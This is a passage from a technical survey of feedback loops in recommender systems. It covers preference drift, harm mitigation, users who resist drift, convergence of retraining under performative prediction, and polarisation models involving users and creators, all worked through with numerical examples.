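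If the ratings contain no noise, a stronger result than the proposition holds. The rating y = p·q determines both the push, ηyq, and the factor by which the preferences must shrink to return to length 1, which is √(1 + (2η + η²)y²). After each rating, the recommender can work out what the next one would have been without the earlier showings. In the example, the factor after the first item is 1.065, and multiplying the second rating by it gives 1.065 × 0.563 = 0.6, the original value. With as many independent items as there are attributes, the recommender can recover p₀ exactly, and no other starting preferences fit the ratings.

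By then the user's preferences have shifted, so the mix has to bring them back before it can hold them in place. The calculation also requires knowing η, which may differ from person to person. Noisy ratings add further errors, and the paper leaves designing an estimator for them to future work. It also raises two other problems at least as serious in practice. The item vectors are themselves estimates, and a click or viewing time may not reflect what a person really likes.

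### Users who go elsewhere

In the models so far, the user consumes every recommended item. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) models users who can decline a recommendation and choose for themselves, including items from outside the platform, some of which are harmful. The recommender never shows harmful items. If it shows a single item q, the user accepts it with probability e^(p·q)/(e^(p·q) + c), so users decline more often when c is larger. A user who declines chooses among all items, on and off the platform, each with a probability proportional to e^(p·q).

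If preferences are fixed, the best policy is to show the items with the highest scores, however much weight the designer puts on avoiding harm (Theorem 1, 2024). More clicks on the platform mean fewer choices outside it, so the goals of getting clicks and avoiding harm coincide. They can diverge when preferences change. In the model, the user's preferences p move on average towards whatever the user chooses, and partly back towards an inherent profile p₀. Choosing a popular item that resembles harmful ones can therefore make the harmful ones more attractive the next time the user declines a recommendation.

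For any fixed policy, a stationary point is a weighted average of p₀ and the items the user chooses at that point. Theorem 2 (2024) shows that if the item vectors are short enough, the map defining the stationary point is a contraction, so exactly one such point exists. With the 100 films, 12 attributes and other settings of the paper's experiments, this condition can hold only if every affinity p₀·q lies between about −0.0004 and 0.0004, which means the user finds all films almost equally attractive.

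Chee and colleagues state that one can always meet the condition by shrinking the item vectors and lengthening p₀ in proportion, which leaves the initial scores unchanged. But the limit shrinks as p₀ gets longer. The change also makes consumption matter less for later scores, so it produces a different model. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in all their simulations the preferences converged to the calculated stationary point. They list the general conditions for convergence as an open question.

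The simulations used film vectors fitted to MovieLens ratings and counted a film as harmful if it had the worst grade in any category of IMDb's parental guide. For action films, a policy that took preference change into account obtained clicks on 81.0% of recommendations, and users chose a harmful film 5.5% of the time. With a policy that was optimal for fixed preferences, the figures were 77.8% for clicks and 7.1% for harmful choices. A third policy, which alternated between choosing the best items for the current profile and recalculating the profile, did little better than the fixed-preference policy. Theorem 3 (2024) shows that this alternating approach can be arbitrarily bad, because the weight on harm doesn't affect which items it chooses. The first policy's advantage varied by genre, and its advantage over the third was negligible for fantasy films. The first policy works by moving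 the user's profile to a safer place, so it doesn't leave preferences where they were.

### Users who resist the drift themselves

A person who notices that recommendations are changing their views can also click less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, ask how well this works. Opinions again lie between −1 and 1, and a user who clicks on content q moves to

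α p₀ + β p̄ + γ q,

where p̄ is a weighted average of the opinions of the people they listen to, and the three weights sum to 1. A user who does not click moves to (α p₀ + β p̄)/(α + β), which leaves out the content but keeps the influence of other people. In the model of Rossi and colleagues, by contrast, an article affects a reader who merely sees the headline, so clicking less would not protect them directly.

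The paper compares two models of how users click. A passive user always clicks with the same probability. A reactive user's click probability is divided by a fixed number greater than 1, such as 1.2, whenever their opinion is at least δ away from p₀, and it never goes back up. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh had earlier studied a single user with preset click times and no social network.

Suppose the platform always recommends the same content, everyone else always clicks, and constant clicking would move the reactive user's opinion more than δ from p₀. The reactive user's click probability then converges to zero with probability 1 (Proposition 2, 2025). The proof resembles the one for weak degeneracy. If the click probability stayed above some positive level forever, a long enough run of clicks would eventually push the opinion more than δ from p₀ and lower the probability again.

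The paper concludes that the user eventually stops clicking and that, without a social network, their opinion returns to p₀ for good. Both conclusions are too strong when there is no social network. Once the opinion is back within δ, the click probability stays at a fixed positive value, so the user is certain to click again eventually. The clicks become ever rarer but never end, and each one moves the opinion away from p₀ again, although the expected opinion converges to p₀.

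In a social network, a user can resist only part of the platform's influence, because other users pass some of it on. One of the paper's simulations has 100 users with an initial opinion of −1 and weights of α = 0.4, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. If the platform always recommends content at +1 and everyone listens equally to the whole group, the paper's formulas give a long-run opinion of 0.11 for the 99 users who always click. If the remaining user is passive and clicks 90% of the time, their opinion ends at an average of 0.02. If that user is reactive instead, they avoid most of the drift and end at −0.78.

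Clicking less also means giving up content that the user may enjoy. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh measure a user's satisfaction as a weighted combination of the reward from clicks and the final distance from p₀. With a reward of 1 per click, the reactive user in this example does better in the long run if the reward has a weight below 0.47. But someone who never clicked would do equally well, because the reactive user's share of clicks also falls to zero. They therefore also prove that reacting can leave the user better off over a limited period, during which the user still clicks on some items, if preserving the opinion matters enough to the user.

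They also simulated a platform that tries random content every fifth turn and otherwise repeats whatever has had the highest click rate. When it found content closer to the reactive user's opinion, that user cut back less often. The refusals barely lowered the click rate of all 100 users together, because the other 99 clicked on everything. For the same reason, any difference in click rate between pieces of content came from this one user's clicks.

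## Does a model retrained on data it has influenced converge?

The models so far follow one person from one recommendation to the next and specify how that person reacts. A platform usually deploys a model, collects data from everyone who uses it, fits a new model to those data and deploys that one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this cycle for any system whose predictions influence the outcomes it predicts, and includes recommendations that shape preferences as an example. It assumes a limit on how strongly the data can respond to a change in the model, but does not otherwise specify how people react.

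In this framework, θ is the model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of the data z that people produce after the platform deploys θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model fits a data point. Retraining replaces θ with G(θ), the model with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ). A model is performatively stable if G(θ) = θ, meaning that retraining on the data it has influenced returns the same model.

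### An example with one number

Let θ be a site's estimate of its users' interest in cooking videos, which also sets how prominently the site shows them. The loss is θ²/2 − zθ, where z is a user's actual interest. For fixed data, the average loss is lowest when θ equals the mean of z. Prominent cooking videos make users more interested in cooking, so the mean interest is 0.2 + 0.3θ. Retraining therefore follows the linear map

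θ(t+1) = 0.2 + 0.3 θ(t).

Starting from θ = 0, repeated retraining gives 0.2, 0.26, 0.278 and 0.283, and converges to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286. At that point, the model predicts an interest of 0.286, and deploying it produces that interest. Without the model's influence, the interest would be 0.2.

### The condition for convergence

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues replaces the slope of 0.3 with three quantities that are defined for models with many parameters. The letters for these quantities had other meanings in earlier sections.

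- Sensitivity (ε): if two models are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one has to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
- Smoothness (β): the slope of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β per unit of change in θ or in z.
- Strong convexity (γ): as θ moves away from the best fit, the slope of the loss rises by at least γ per unit, for every data point.

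If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one performatively stable model, and retraining converges to it from any start (Theorem 3.5, 2020).

The proof compares two models, θ and θ′. Their data are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart. By smoothness, this difference in the data changes the slope of the average loss by at most βε‖θ − θ′‖. The best fit moves until the slope is zero again, and strong convexity makes the slope change by at least γ per unit of movement. The two new models are therefore at most

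‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖

apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, and the result follows from Banach's theorem.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. The distance therefore falls below a chosen limit within ln(initial distance/limit)/(1 − εβ/γ) rounds. In the cooking example, where β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.3, the formula gives at most nine rounds to come within 0.001 of the stable model, and it actually takes five. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that exact convergence would take infinitely many rounds, so in practice one stops when the updates become small enough.

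The theorem also assumes that the platform sees the whole distribution D(θ). For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues require ε < γ/(2β) and a number of data points per round that grows like 1/(εδ)ᵐ, where δ is the permitted error and m is the number of entries in each data point. For ε = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and m = 20, that is more than 10³⁰ data points per round, ignoring constant factors.

### What fails without each assumption

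Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three assumptions is missing.

Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge however weak the feedback is. In the paper's example, the loss is βyθ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. If θ is positive, so is y, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. The outcome then turns negative, and the best choice is 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever. A stable model exists at θ = 0, but retraining reaches it only by starting there. More generally, a stable model exists for any finite sensitivity if the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters are confined to a closed and bounded set (Proposition 4.1, 2020), but retraining may not find it.

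A similar cycle can appear if the loss is strongly convex but not smooth. In an example that is not from the paper, the loss is θ²/2 − s(z)θ, where s(z) is −1 for positive z and 1 otherwise, and z = εθ. The best fit is −1 when z is positive and 1 when z is negative, so θ again jumps back and forth between −1 and 1, even for a tiny ε.

If the feedback is too strong, retraining behaves like the linear maps in the first section that never settle. With a mean interest of 0.2 + 1.1θ, the estimate moves away from the only stable model, and with 0.2 + θ there is no stable model. But the condition ε < γ/β is meant to guarantee convergence even in the worst case, so a particular system that violates it may still converge.

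If the data respond abruptly, no finite ε exists. In another example from the paper, with squared-error loss, the outcome is 0 when θ is at least ½ and 1 when it is lower. Retraining moves any θ of at least ½ to 0 and any lower θ to 1, so no model is stable. Real responses can be abrupt when an institution acts on a threshold. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where a student's chance of graduating jumps at the predicted score below which schools intervene.

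### A stable model and an optimal one

Retraining treats the latest data as given. A designer who knew how the data depend on θ could instead minimise the performative risk, the average loss of a model on the data that it will itself produce. In the cooking example, the performative risk is

θ²/2 − (0.2 + 0.3θ)θ = 0.2θ² − 0.2θ,

which is lowest at θ = 0.5. This is the performatively optimal model. Its risk is −0.05, against −0.041 for the stable model at 0.286. But it is not stable. At θ = 0.5, the mean interest is 0.35, so a team that retrained would lower θ to 0.35, then to 0.305, and eventually to 0.286.

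The optimal model overestimates users' interest because the loss is lower when interest is stronger, and greater prominence increases interest. The squared error (z − θ)²/2 differs from this loss only by the term z²/2, which the model cannot affect while the data are fixed, so retraining takes the same path with either loss. But the term does affect which model is optimal. With the squared error, the stable model is also optimal if the spread of interests stays constant.

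Even with squared error, the optimal model can be one that makes people easier to predict. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, applied here to a viewer who either clicks or does not, the chance of a click on one kind of video is ½ + 0.2 + 0.2θ, and the model predicts ½ + θ. The stable model has θ = 0.25 and correctly predicts 75%. The optimal model has θ = 0.33 and predicts 83%, although the true chance is 77%. Its prediction is less accurate, but it moves the chance of a click further from one half, from 75% to 77%. This makes individual clicks less uncertain, which lowers the expected loss by more than the inaccuracy raises it. "Optimal" therefore refers only to the designer's loss, and a platform that minimises performative risk may be steering its users.

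For a loss that changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one (Theorem 4.3, 2020). This bound is useful only when the feedback is weak. If the mean interest is 0.8θ, with θ between −1 and 1, retraining converges to the unique stable model, θ = 0. But the performative risk is θ²/2 − 0.8θ² = −0.3θ², which is highest at zero, so retraining converges to the worst model by this measure. Here L is 1 and the bound is 1.6, while the full range of θ is only 2. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly shows that predictions can meet a very demanding standard of calibration (agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) and still maximise the performative risk.

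### Users who respond gradually

In the original framework, the data depend only on the current model, as if users forgot every earlier recommendation. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new distribution depend on both the current model and the previous distribution. They define the sensitivity ε so that it limits both effects. A unit of change in either one shifts the new distribution by at most ε. Retraining then converges to a stable pair, a model and a distribution that reproduce each other, if

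ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

The distance again shrinks by a constant factor per round (Theorem 4). If β = γ, the sensitivity must be below ½ instead of below 1.

Their example shows that a stricter condition is necessary in general. Suppose the outcome is 1 + 0.6θ without memory and 1 + 0.6z + 0.6θ with memory, where z is the previous outcome. Retraining with squared error converges to 2.5 in the first case. In the second, each new model equals the previous outcome, so θ(t+1) = 1 + 1.2θ(t), which grows without limit. Memory increases the total response because, if the platform kept one model forever, a one-unit change in θ would eventually shift the outcome by 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5 units, compared with 0.6 without memory.

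Memory can also delay a response without increasing it. In a geometrically decaying environment, each round keeps a share λ of the old distribution and takes the rest from D(θ). The cooking example becomes

z(t+1) = λ z(t) + (1 − λ)(0.2 + 0.3θ).

If λ = 0.9 and the site retrains every round, the distance to the stable point is multiplied by 0.93 each round instead of 0.3. Closing 99% of that distance takes 64 rounds instead of four, but the estimate still ends at 0.286. The condition of Brown and colleagues does not cover this case, because the joint sensitivity is at least λ = 0.9, far above the limit of ½. The condition excludes populations that change slowly, even though retraining converges for them here.

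A gradual response can even stabilise a loop. Suppose users tire of what the site promotes, so that without memory their mean interest is 0.2 − 1.5θ and retraining overshoots more in every round. With λ = 0.9, the factor per round is 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, and retraining converges. The delayed boredom in the earlier section produced cycles because the pull responded only to an old preference. Here a small part of the response begins at once, and the site retrains before the rest arrives.

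A platform could also wait for users to settle before each retraining. Brown and colleagues prove that this works, but the number of rounds needed for an error δ is of order (log 1/δ)² instead of log 1/δ. In the cooking example with λ = 0.9, retraining every 20 rounds removes 99% of the distance with five retrainings, but takes 100 rounds. They find the same trade-off between computation and elapsed time in simulations where three groups of loan applicants adapt to a credit-scoring model at different speeds. When applicants responded weakly or moderately to the model, its accuracy was high long before it converged.

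Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, also hold each decision fixed for a while, but they aim for the optimal point instead of the stable one. They require strong convexity greater than twice the product of sensitivity and smoothness. They also assume mixture dominance, meaning data from an intermediate decision never give a higher average loss than a mixture of the data from the two decisions on either side. These conditions make the performative risk strongly convex. The cooking example satisfies them with feedback of 0.3 but not with 0.8, where the stable model was the worst.

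To bring the expected squared distance from the optimum below ω, their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ω rounds if the designer can calculate how decisions shift the data. If the designer can observe only the resulting loss, it needs on the order of d²/ω² rounds, where d is the number of parameters. Both rates leave out logarithmic factors.

Ray and colleagues tested the algorithms in simulations based on a parking-price experiment in San Francisco. For one block, they estimated λ at 0.959 per week. At that rate, only 28% of the effect of a new price appears within eight weeks, when the city typically changed prices again. Viewers may respond differently from drivers, and the simulation assumed a linear response, but the figure illustrates how little of a slow response may appear within one retraining period.

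### Convergence under strong feedback

Two papers from 2026 weaken the original conditions in different ways. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) keeps a linear response but allows it to be arbitrarily strong. In its example, the time people spend watching a video depends partly on a stable signal s, such as the video's quality, and partly on the prediction θ, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. The average watch time is s + bθ, where b is the strength of the feedback.

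Adding a penalty of δθ² to the squared error, a common technique called regularisation, changes the retraining map to

θ(t+1) = (s + bθ(t))/(1 + δ).

The estimate converges whenever |b| < 1 + δ. With s = 0.2 and b = 1.1, it diverges without a penalty and converges to 0.2/0.9 = 0.222 with δ = 1. But the model then consistently predicts too little watch time, because the watch time it produces is 0.2 + 1.1 × 0.222 = 0.444, twice the prediction.

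For ranking videos, such an error is harmless if the feedback is equally strong for all of them, since every prediction is then the same multiple of its signal. Hardt notes that this proportionality can fail when the feedback differs between items. Suppose that video A has a signal of 0.5 and feedback of 0.2, and video B a signal of 0.4 and feedback of 0.6. The estimates settle at s/(1 + δ − b):

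| Penalty δ | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.179 | 0.167 |

Without a penalty, the video with the weaker signal ranks first because it gains more from being prominent. A penalty of 2 restores the order of the signals but makes the predictions much too low.

Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback using three successive models. In the cooking example, the first three estimates are 0, 0.2 and 0.26. The estimate changes by 0.2 and then by 0.06, so the feedback is 0.06/0.2 = 0.3, and one can calculate the stable model without further retraining. The method requires noiseless data and constant feedback.

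Farina and Perdomo drop all assumptions about how people respond. They cite a 2026 result that, once the feedback is too strong for the original theorem, finding a single stable model can be PPAD-hard, which means no efficient general method is known. They instead consider a mixture of models, from which the platform draws one at random each time. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

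Their theorem concerns learning algorithms with low regret, where regret is the algorithm's total loss over T rounds minus that of the best single model in hindsight. An equal-weight mixture of all T models is stable up to an error of regret/T, in expectation. For gradient descent, this error shrinks like 1/√T if the loss is convex and like (log T)/T if it is strongly convex.

The example with the threshold at ½ shows how much weaker this kind of stability is. Suppose the platform fits each model to all past data instead of only the latest, so its estimate is the average of all past outcomes. Starting from 0, the next estimates are 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on. The models approach ½ and their mixture becomes stable, but the outcomes keep alternating between 0 and 1, so people's behaviour never settles.

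The result extends to users with memory, such as listeners whose tastes reflect all the playlists a music platform has recommended to them. For these users, it guarantees only that no fixed model would have predicted the recorded history much better than the sequence of models the platform used. It does not establish what that history would have been under other recommendations.

### Why recommenders strain the framework

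The items a recommender shows determine which items it receives data about. With the softmax rule and two items, a change in the difference between their scores can change each item's share of the showings by up to κ/4 times that amount. At κ = 10, a change of 0.02 can shift each share by five percentage points. The data therefore becomes more sensitive to θ as the sharpness κ grows. If the recommender always shows the top item, the sensitivity has no finite bound, because a tiny change in θ can replace one item with another.

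This does not prevent convergence if the model can fit each item separately and every item continues to appear. Hardt's proof holds even when deployment changes how often each item appears, because the best prediction for an item does not depend on its frequency. Lankireddy and colleagues found that the estimate converges for every positive κ when tastes are fixed. Neither result covers a recommender that stops showing some items.

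The viewer from the first section likes comedies at 0.4 and documentaries at 0.6, and here these tastes stay fixed. The recommender always shows the item with the higher estimate, and a slight penalty pulls any estimate without data towards zero. If it starts with comedies, it learns θ ≈ (0.4, 0) and continues to show comedies. If it starts with documentaries, it learns θ ≈ (0, 0.6) and continues to show documentaries. Both models are performatively stable, since each fits the data it produces, but with the first, the recommender never shows documentaries and so never learns that the viewer prefers them.

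Khenissi, Boujelbene and Nasraoui (2020), in *Theoretical Modeling of the Iterative Properties of User Discovery*, call relevant but unseen content the user's blind spot. They divide items into groups, such as film genres, and assume that users see only what the recommender shows them, that users rate all of it, and that the recommender ranks groups closer to those already seen above more distant ones. If a user has seen more groups than fit in one list of recommendations, those groups fill every place in the list, so no new group ever appears (Lemma 3.4) and the blind spot is permanent.

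The lemma follows almost directly from the ranking assumption, so its relevance depends on how well that assumption holds. Khenissi and colleagues tested the assumption on a million film ratings from MovieLens. A matrix-factorisation model predicted an average rating of 3.13 for films from genres a user had already seen and 3.00 for films from unseen genres. The difference was statistically significant, but the lemma requires every seen group to rank above every unseen one, which is a much stronger condition than an average gap of 0.13.

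They then simulated the loop with ten recommendations per round, using a model to fill in missing ratings. The number of genres seen hardly increased, even when users rated only some of the recommended films. The paper also reports that the average number of new genres per round fell towards zero, but this would happen with any recommender, because MovieLens has 18 genres and the average over n rounds cannot exceed 18/n. The size of the remaining blind spot is more informative, and it shrank when the recommender chose part of each list at random.

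Matrix factorisation also violates the convexity assumption. With one attribute per item, the squared error for a rating of 1 is (1 − θq)². This is zero at θ = q = 1 and at θ = q = −1, but it is 1 at the midpoint between them, where a convex loss could not exceed zero. If the item vectors are fixed, the loss for a single rating is convex but not strongly convex, because moving θ perpendicular to q does not change it. A penalty on the length of θ makes the loss strongly convex in this case, but does not make it convex when the item vectors are learned too. The instability that Kalimeris and colleagues found for a matrix-factorisation recommender therefore does not contradict the convergence theorem.

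*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as depending on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. Two sets of parameters that make the same predictions then produce the same data, as they should in a recommender, where users see only the items. In contrast, Farina and Perdomo's guarantees for gradient descent require a convex loss, but they make no assumptions about users.

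Tests of retraining on recorded data cannot show whether real recommenders meet these conditions, because the recorded users cannot react to the new models. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre, 2025) proposes a method for comparing how algorithms behave when retrained on such data, so it leaves out the feedback that the theorem is about. The paper uses "stability" to mean that a model retains patterns it learned earlier, not that retraining returns the same model. Brown and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to verify that a population responds by a fixed rule, let alone determine how sensitive that rule is.

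## What changes when many users and creators share one system?

Retraining combines data from everyone on a platform into a single distribution, which can settle even if no individual's preferences do. The site described earlier shows random videos for and against a proposal, and each video moves a viewer's p a tenth of the way towards its stance. If the site draws a video separately for each of a million viewers, every p keeps fluctuating, but the share of viewers in each part of the scale soon stops changing. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh describe a related result by Lanzetti and colleagues, in which recommendations influence every individual but the population's distribution of opinions can stay the same.

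If the site instead shows the same random video to everyone, each video shrinks the gap between any two viewers by a tenth. They all end up with the same opinion, but that opinion keeps changing, so neither individual opinions nor the population average settles.

### One message for everyone

Content that brings people together under this averaging rule can divide them under biased assimilation. *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (Hązła, Jin and colleagues, 2019) represents each person by a vector p of length 1, with one entry per topic, and each campaign message by a vector q of length 1. Everyone who receives q changes by the rule that Dean and Morgenstern later adopted, and η again sets the strength of the effect.

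In one of the paper's examples, an advertiser links a new product, on which nobody has an opinion yet, to an existing political value. Two people score 0.6 and −0.6 on that value, and both score 0.8 on an unrelated topic. After one advertisement with η = 1, the first person scores 0.71 on the value and 0.25 on the product, and the second scores −0.71 and −0.25. Both drop to 0.66 on the topic they agreed about. The advertiser only wanted to sell the product, but the angle between the two people's opinions grows from 74° to 98°.

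Random messages have a similar effect. Hązła and colleagues show that if opinions start evenly spread and each message points in a random direction, the population splits into two equal clusters with opposite opinions. According to *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics* (Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2021), the proof covers two topics and relies on a martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value equals its current value.

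One can reconstruct the argument by tracking the angle between two people. A message that both like, or both dislike, usually brings them closer together. A message that one likes slightly and the other dislikes slightly drives them apart. Averaged over all directions, these effects cancel exactly, so the expected angle never changes. This makes the angle a martingale, and a bounded martingale must converge. Since the angle keeps changing while it is strictly between 0° and 180°, it can only converge to 0° or 180°. Its expected value stays the same, so two people who start 60° apart end up opposed with probability 60/180, or one third, and in agreement with probability two thirds. The strength of the messages, η, affects only how long this takes.

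No individual settles in this model, because each new message moves both clusters. Only the relation between people becomes permanent.

Competing campaigns do not necessarily prevent the split. Hązła and colleagues prove that if two campaigns with sufficiently similar messages take turns at random, everyone still gathers at two opposite points. They also note that under their rule q and −q have exactly the same effect on everyone, which is questionable. In its defence, they cite an experiment on social media in which exposure to opposing views made beliefs more polarised, but they acknowledge that other research has found the reverse in some settings.

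### Polarisation that comes and goes

Gaitonde and colleagues call a population strongly polarised if, with probability 1, its distance from a state in which any two opinions are equal or opposite goes to zero. They show that a population may not become strongly polarised when each message concerns only one topic.

The case of two equally likely topics shows why. A message on the first topic multiplies the ratio of a person's first entry to their second by 1 + η, and a message on the second topic divides it by 1 + η. Everyone's position therefore depends only on D, the number of messages on the first topic minus the number on the second. When D is far from zero, one topic dominates everyone's opinions, and the population is nearly polarised. But D is a random walk that returns to zero infinitely often, and each time it does, everyone returns to their starting position.

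The population still polarises in a weaker sense, because the chance of finding it far from a polarised state approaches zero as the number of messages grows. With η = 0.1, a person who starts at 45° to both topics is within 1.3° of one of them when D is at least 40 or at most −40. The chance that D lies between those values is about 30% after 10,000 messages and 3% after a million.

Gaitonde and colleagues also prove strong polarisation for two variants of the model with any number of topics, if the messages are close to uniformly random. In one, people respond only to whether they agree with a message, not how much. In the other, they also influence one another. *Inevitability of Polarization in Geometric Opinion Exchange* (2024) removes the outside messages and finds that a modest form of biased assimilation between people is enough to align their opinions on different topics.

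### One recommender for many users

Personalised content can divide people even if they are attracted to whatever they see. Lankireddy and colleagues study this in a model with N users, one of whom visits the platform at each turn. The recommender describes user n by a list aₙ of m known attributes. It estimates that user's preferences as the product θaₙ, where θ is now a table of numbers that it refits by least squares to the responses of all users. One user's visit can therefore change what another user is recommended. Each visit moves the visitor's preferences towards the item shown. These moves shrink over time roughly as 1/t, which allows preferences to settle.

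Consider the stationary points at which the estimates are right for everyone. The preferences pₙ of each user then equal the average of the items that the softmax rule shows to someone with those preferences:

pₙ = Σᵢ πᵢ(pₙ) qᵢ,

where πᵢ is the probability of item i. This is the same condition as for a single user (Theorem 4.2, 2025). Other users therefore do not change where someone's preferences can come to rest in this way, but they can affect which of the possible points that person reaches.

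When κ is small enough, only one set of preferences meets the condition, so all users end up with identical preferences for a mixture of items. When κ is large, users form groups that each prefer one item, so each person's tastes are narrow but the population keeps some of its variety.

Lankireddy and colleagues say that all stationary points with correct estimates are asymptotically stable, which is too strong. With one comedy (1, 0) and one documentary (0, 1), an even taste for both is always stationary. But if the comedy entry of a user's preferences is above ½ by a small amount d, the comedy's share of the showings is above ½ by about κd/2. When κ is above 2, this is more than d, so the slight preference grows and the point is unstable.

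Correct estimates for every user are not always possible because θ has only m columns to describe N users. Theorem 4.3 (2025) gives two sufficient conditions.

- As many attributes as users: m = N, and no user's attributes are a combination of the others'. All stationary points then have correct estimates. But θ can now fit each user separately, so the recommender learns nothing about one person from another.
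- A shared constant: the attribute lists lie on a hyperplane, which the platform can ensure by adding an entry of 1 to each list. The recommender can then give everyone the same estimate, however many users there are. This estimate is correct at a stationary point where all users have the same preferences.

The second condition guarantees that such a point can exist, but not that users will reach it. In a simulation with 100 users and random attributes, the largest group sharing a favourite item grew to about 70. When the attributes satisfied the second condition, all 100 users ended up with the same favourite. Lankireddy and colleagues think this is probably because the recommender cannot personalise for so many people. Its estimates improve because the users become easier to describe.

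### Users the recommender confuses

Someone's preferences can also end up in the wrong group because the recommender treats them too much like another user. In a simulation with κ = 12, three users had the attributes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.9, 0.1). Whatever the third user liked, the estimate for them was 90% of the first user's estimate plus 10% of the second's. The third user's preferences became identical to the first user's. When the third user's attributes were (0.1, 0.9) instead, their preferences became identical to the second user's. Each user's attributes add up to 1, so the second condition held, but it did not prevent this error.

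How often each user visits also affects where preferences settle. Lankireddy and colleagues gave the third user the attributes (0.99, 0.01), almost the same as the first user's. When the third user made only 2% of the visits and the other two made 49% each, the third user's preferences again ended up like the first's. When the second user made only 2% and the other two made 49% each, the recommender learned to distinguish the first and third users, and their preferences diverged.

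The paper attributes this to the additional data on the third user. The second user's absence may also contribute. The recommender can only separate its estimates for the first and third users by separating those for the first and second 100 times as far. This makes the estimate for the second user very inaccurate, but the error matters little if that user is rarely present.

### Creators who follow their audience

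In all these models the available items stay the same. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, let creators change what they make. Both the preferences p of each user and the content q of each creator are vectors of length 1, and the recommender knows them, so there is no estimate θ. One turn has three steps:

1. The recommender picks a creator for each user, for example by the softmax rule.
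2. Each user's preferences change by biased assimilation.
3. Each creator moves towards the average preferences of the users who received their content, with those who disliked it counted negatively.

Creators thus become more like their fans and less like their critics. Theorem 3.3 (2024) assumes that each creator's chance of reaching each user at any turn never falls below some fixed positive value. It also limits the step sizes, ηᵤ for users and η_c for creators, to ηᵤ < ½ and η_c ≤ ηᵤL/2, where L is the weakest effect that any liked or disliked content has on a user. Under these conditions, from almost every starting state, all users and creators eventually come arbitrarily close to a single point or to two opposite points, regardless of the number of topics.

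The proof uses the same repeated-attempts argument as the proof of weak degeneracy. Once everyone is close to the two poles, they stay there, and from almost any other state, some finite sequence of recommendations that has a positive chance of occurring leads there. The argument in the main text assumes that one sequence length works for every state, but the lemma it relies on establishes only that each state has a finite length.

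The proof gives almost no information about how quickly the system polarises, which the paper leaves as an open question. With 50 creators, 100 users and κ = 1, the proof guarantees only that any particular set of recommendations has a chance of at least about 10⁻²⁵⁷ in one turn. Yet in simulations of this size, the system polarised within 1,000 turns.

The poles also stop moving, unlike the clusters described by Hązła and colleagues. All content now comes from creators at one of the poles, so nothing moves the poles any further. Both the individuals and the population therefore settle.

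### Less variety for each user, more for the system

In the simulations by Lin and colleagues, more exploration (a lower κ) led to faster polarisation, both with artificial data and with vectors fitted to MovieLens ratings. When recommendations are nearly random, different creators reach much the same audience, so they all move in similar directions. In the model of Rossi and colleagues, by contrast, the articles are fixed, and more exploration reduces the distortion of a reader's opinion.

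Many platforms first discard all but the k items that suit a user best. This breaks the theorem's assumption, since most creators can no longer reach a given user. The system can then remain forever in n/k clusters, rounded down, where n is the number of creators (Proposition 4.2, 2024). In such a state, each cluster has at least k creators, and its users never see anyone else's content. With 50 creators and k = 10, five clusters can survive. The proposition does not show that the system will reach this state, but simulations with κ = 1 and ten topics support the general idea:

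| k | Variety in one user's recommendations | Polarisation of creators |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (no cut) | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

The middle column is the variance of the content a user receives. The last column is the average absolute inner product between two creators, which is 1 if all creators are at one point or at two opposite points. Creators placed at random would score about 0.27, so a recommender that shows only the best match leaves them about as diverse as they started. Without a cutoff, users still receive varied content, but the variety is poor, since a variance of 0.42 is equivalent to seeing their own pole 88% of the time and the opposite pole 12% of the time.

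Rewarding the recommender for showing content unlike a user's recent recommendations did not prevent polarisation either. On the MovieLens data, a stronger reward increased both the average distance between creators and their polarisation. The average distance is misleading here because it is 1 for two opposite groups of equal size but only 0.36 if one group has 90% of the creators, although both systems are completely polarised.

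These results depend on creators following the average reaction of their current audience and never leaving a crowded niche to find viewers elsewhere. Lin and colleagues also found less polarisation when some of the users' attributes could not change, which they suggest is one reason real platforms are less polarised than the theorem predicts. The cut does not prevent polarisation on a platform that adds a little random traffic, because every creator can then reach every user again, as the theorem assumes. Polarisation could still take extremely long.

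### Recommendations that spread through friends

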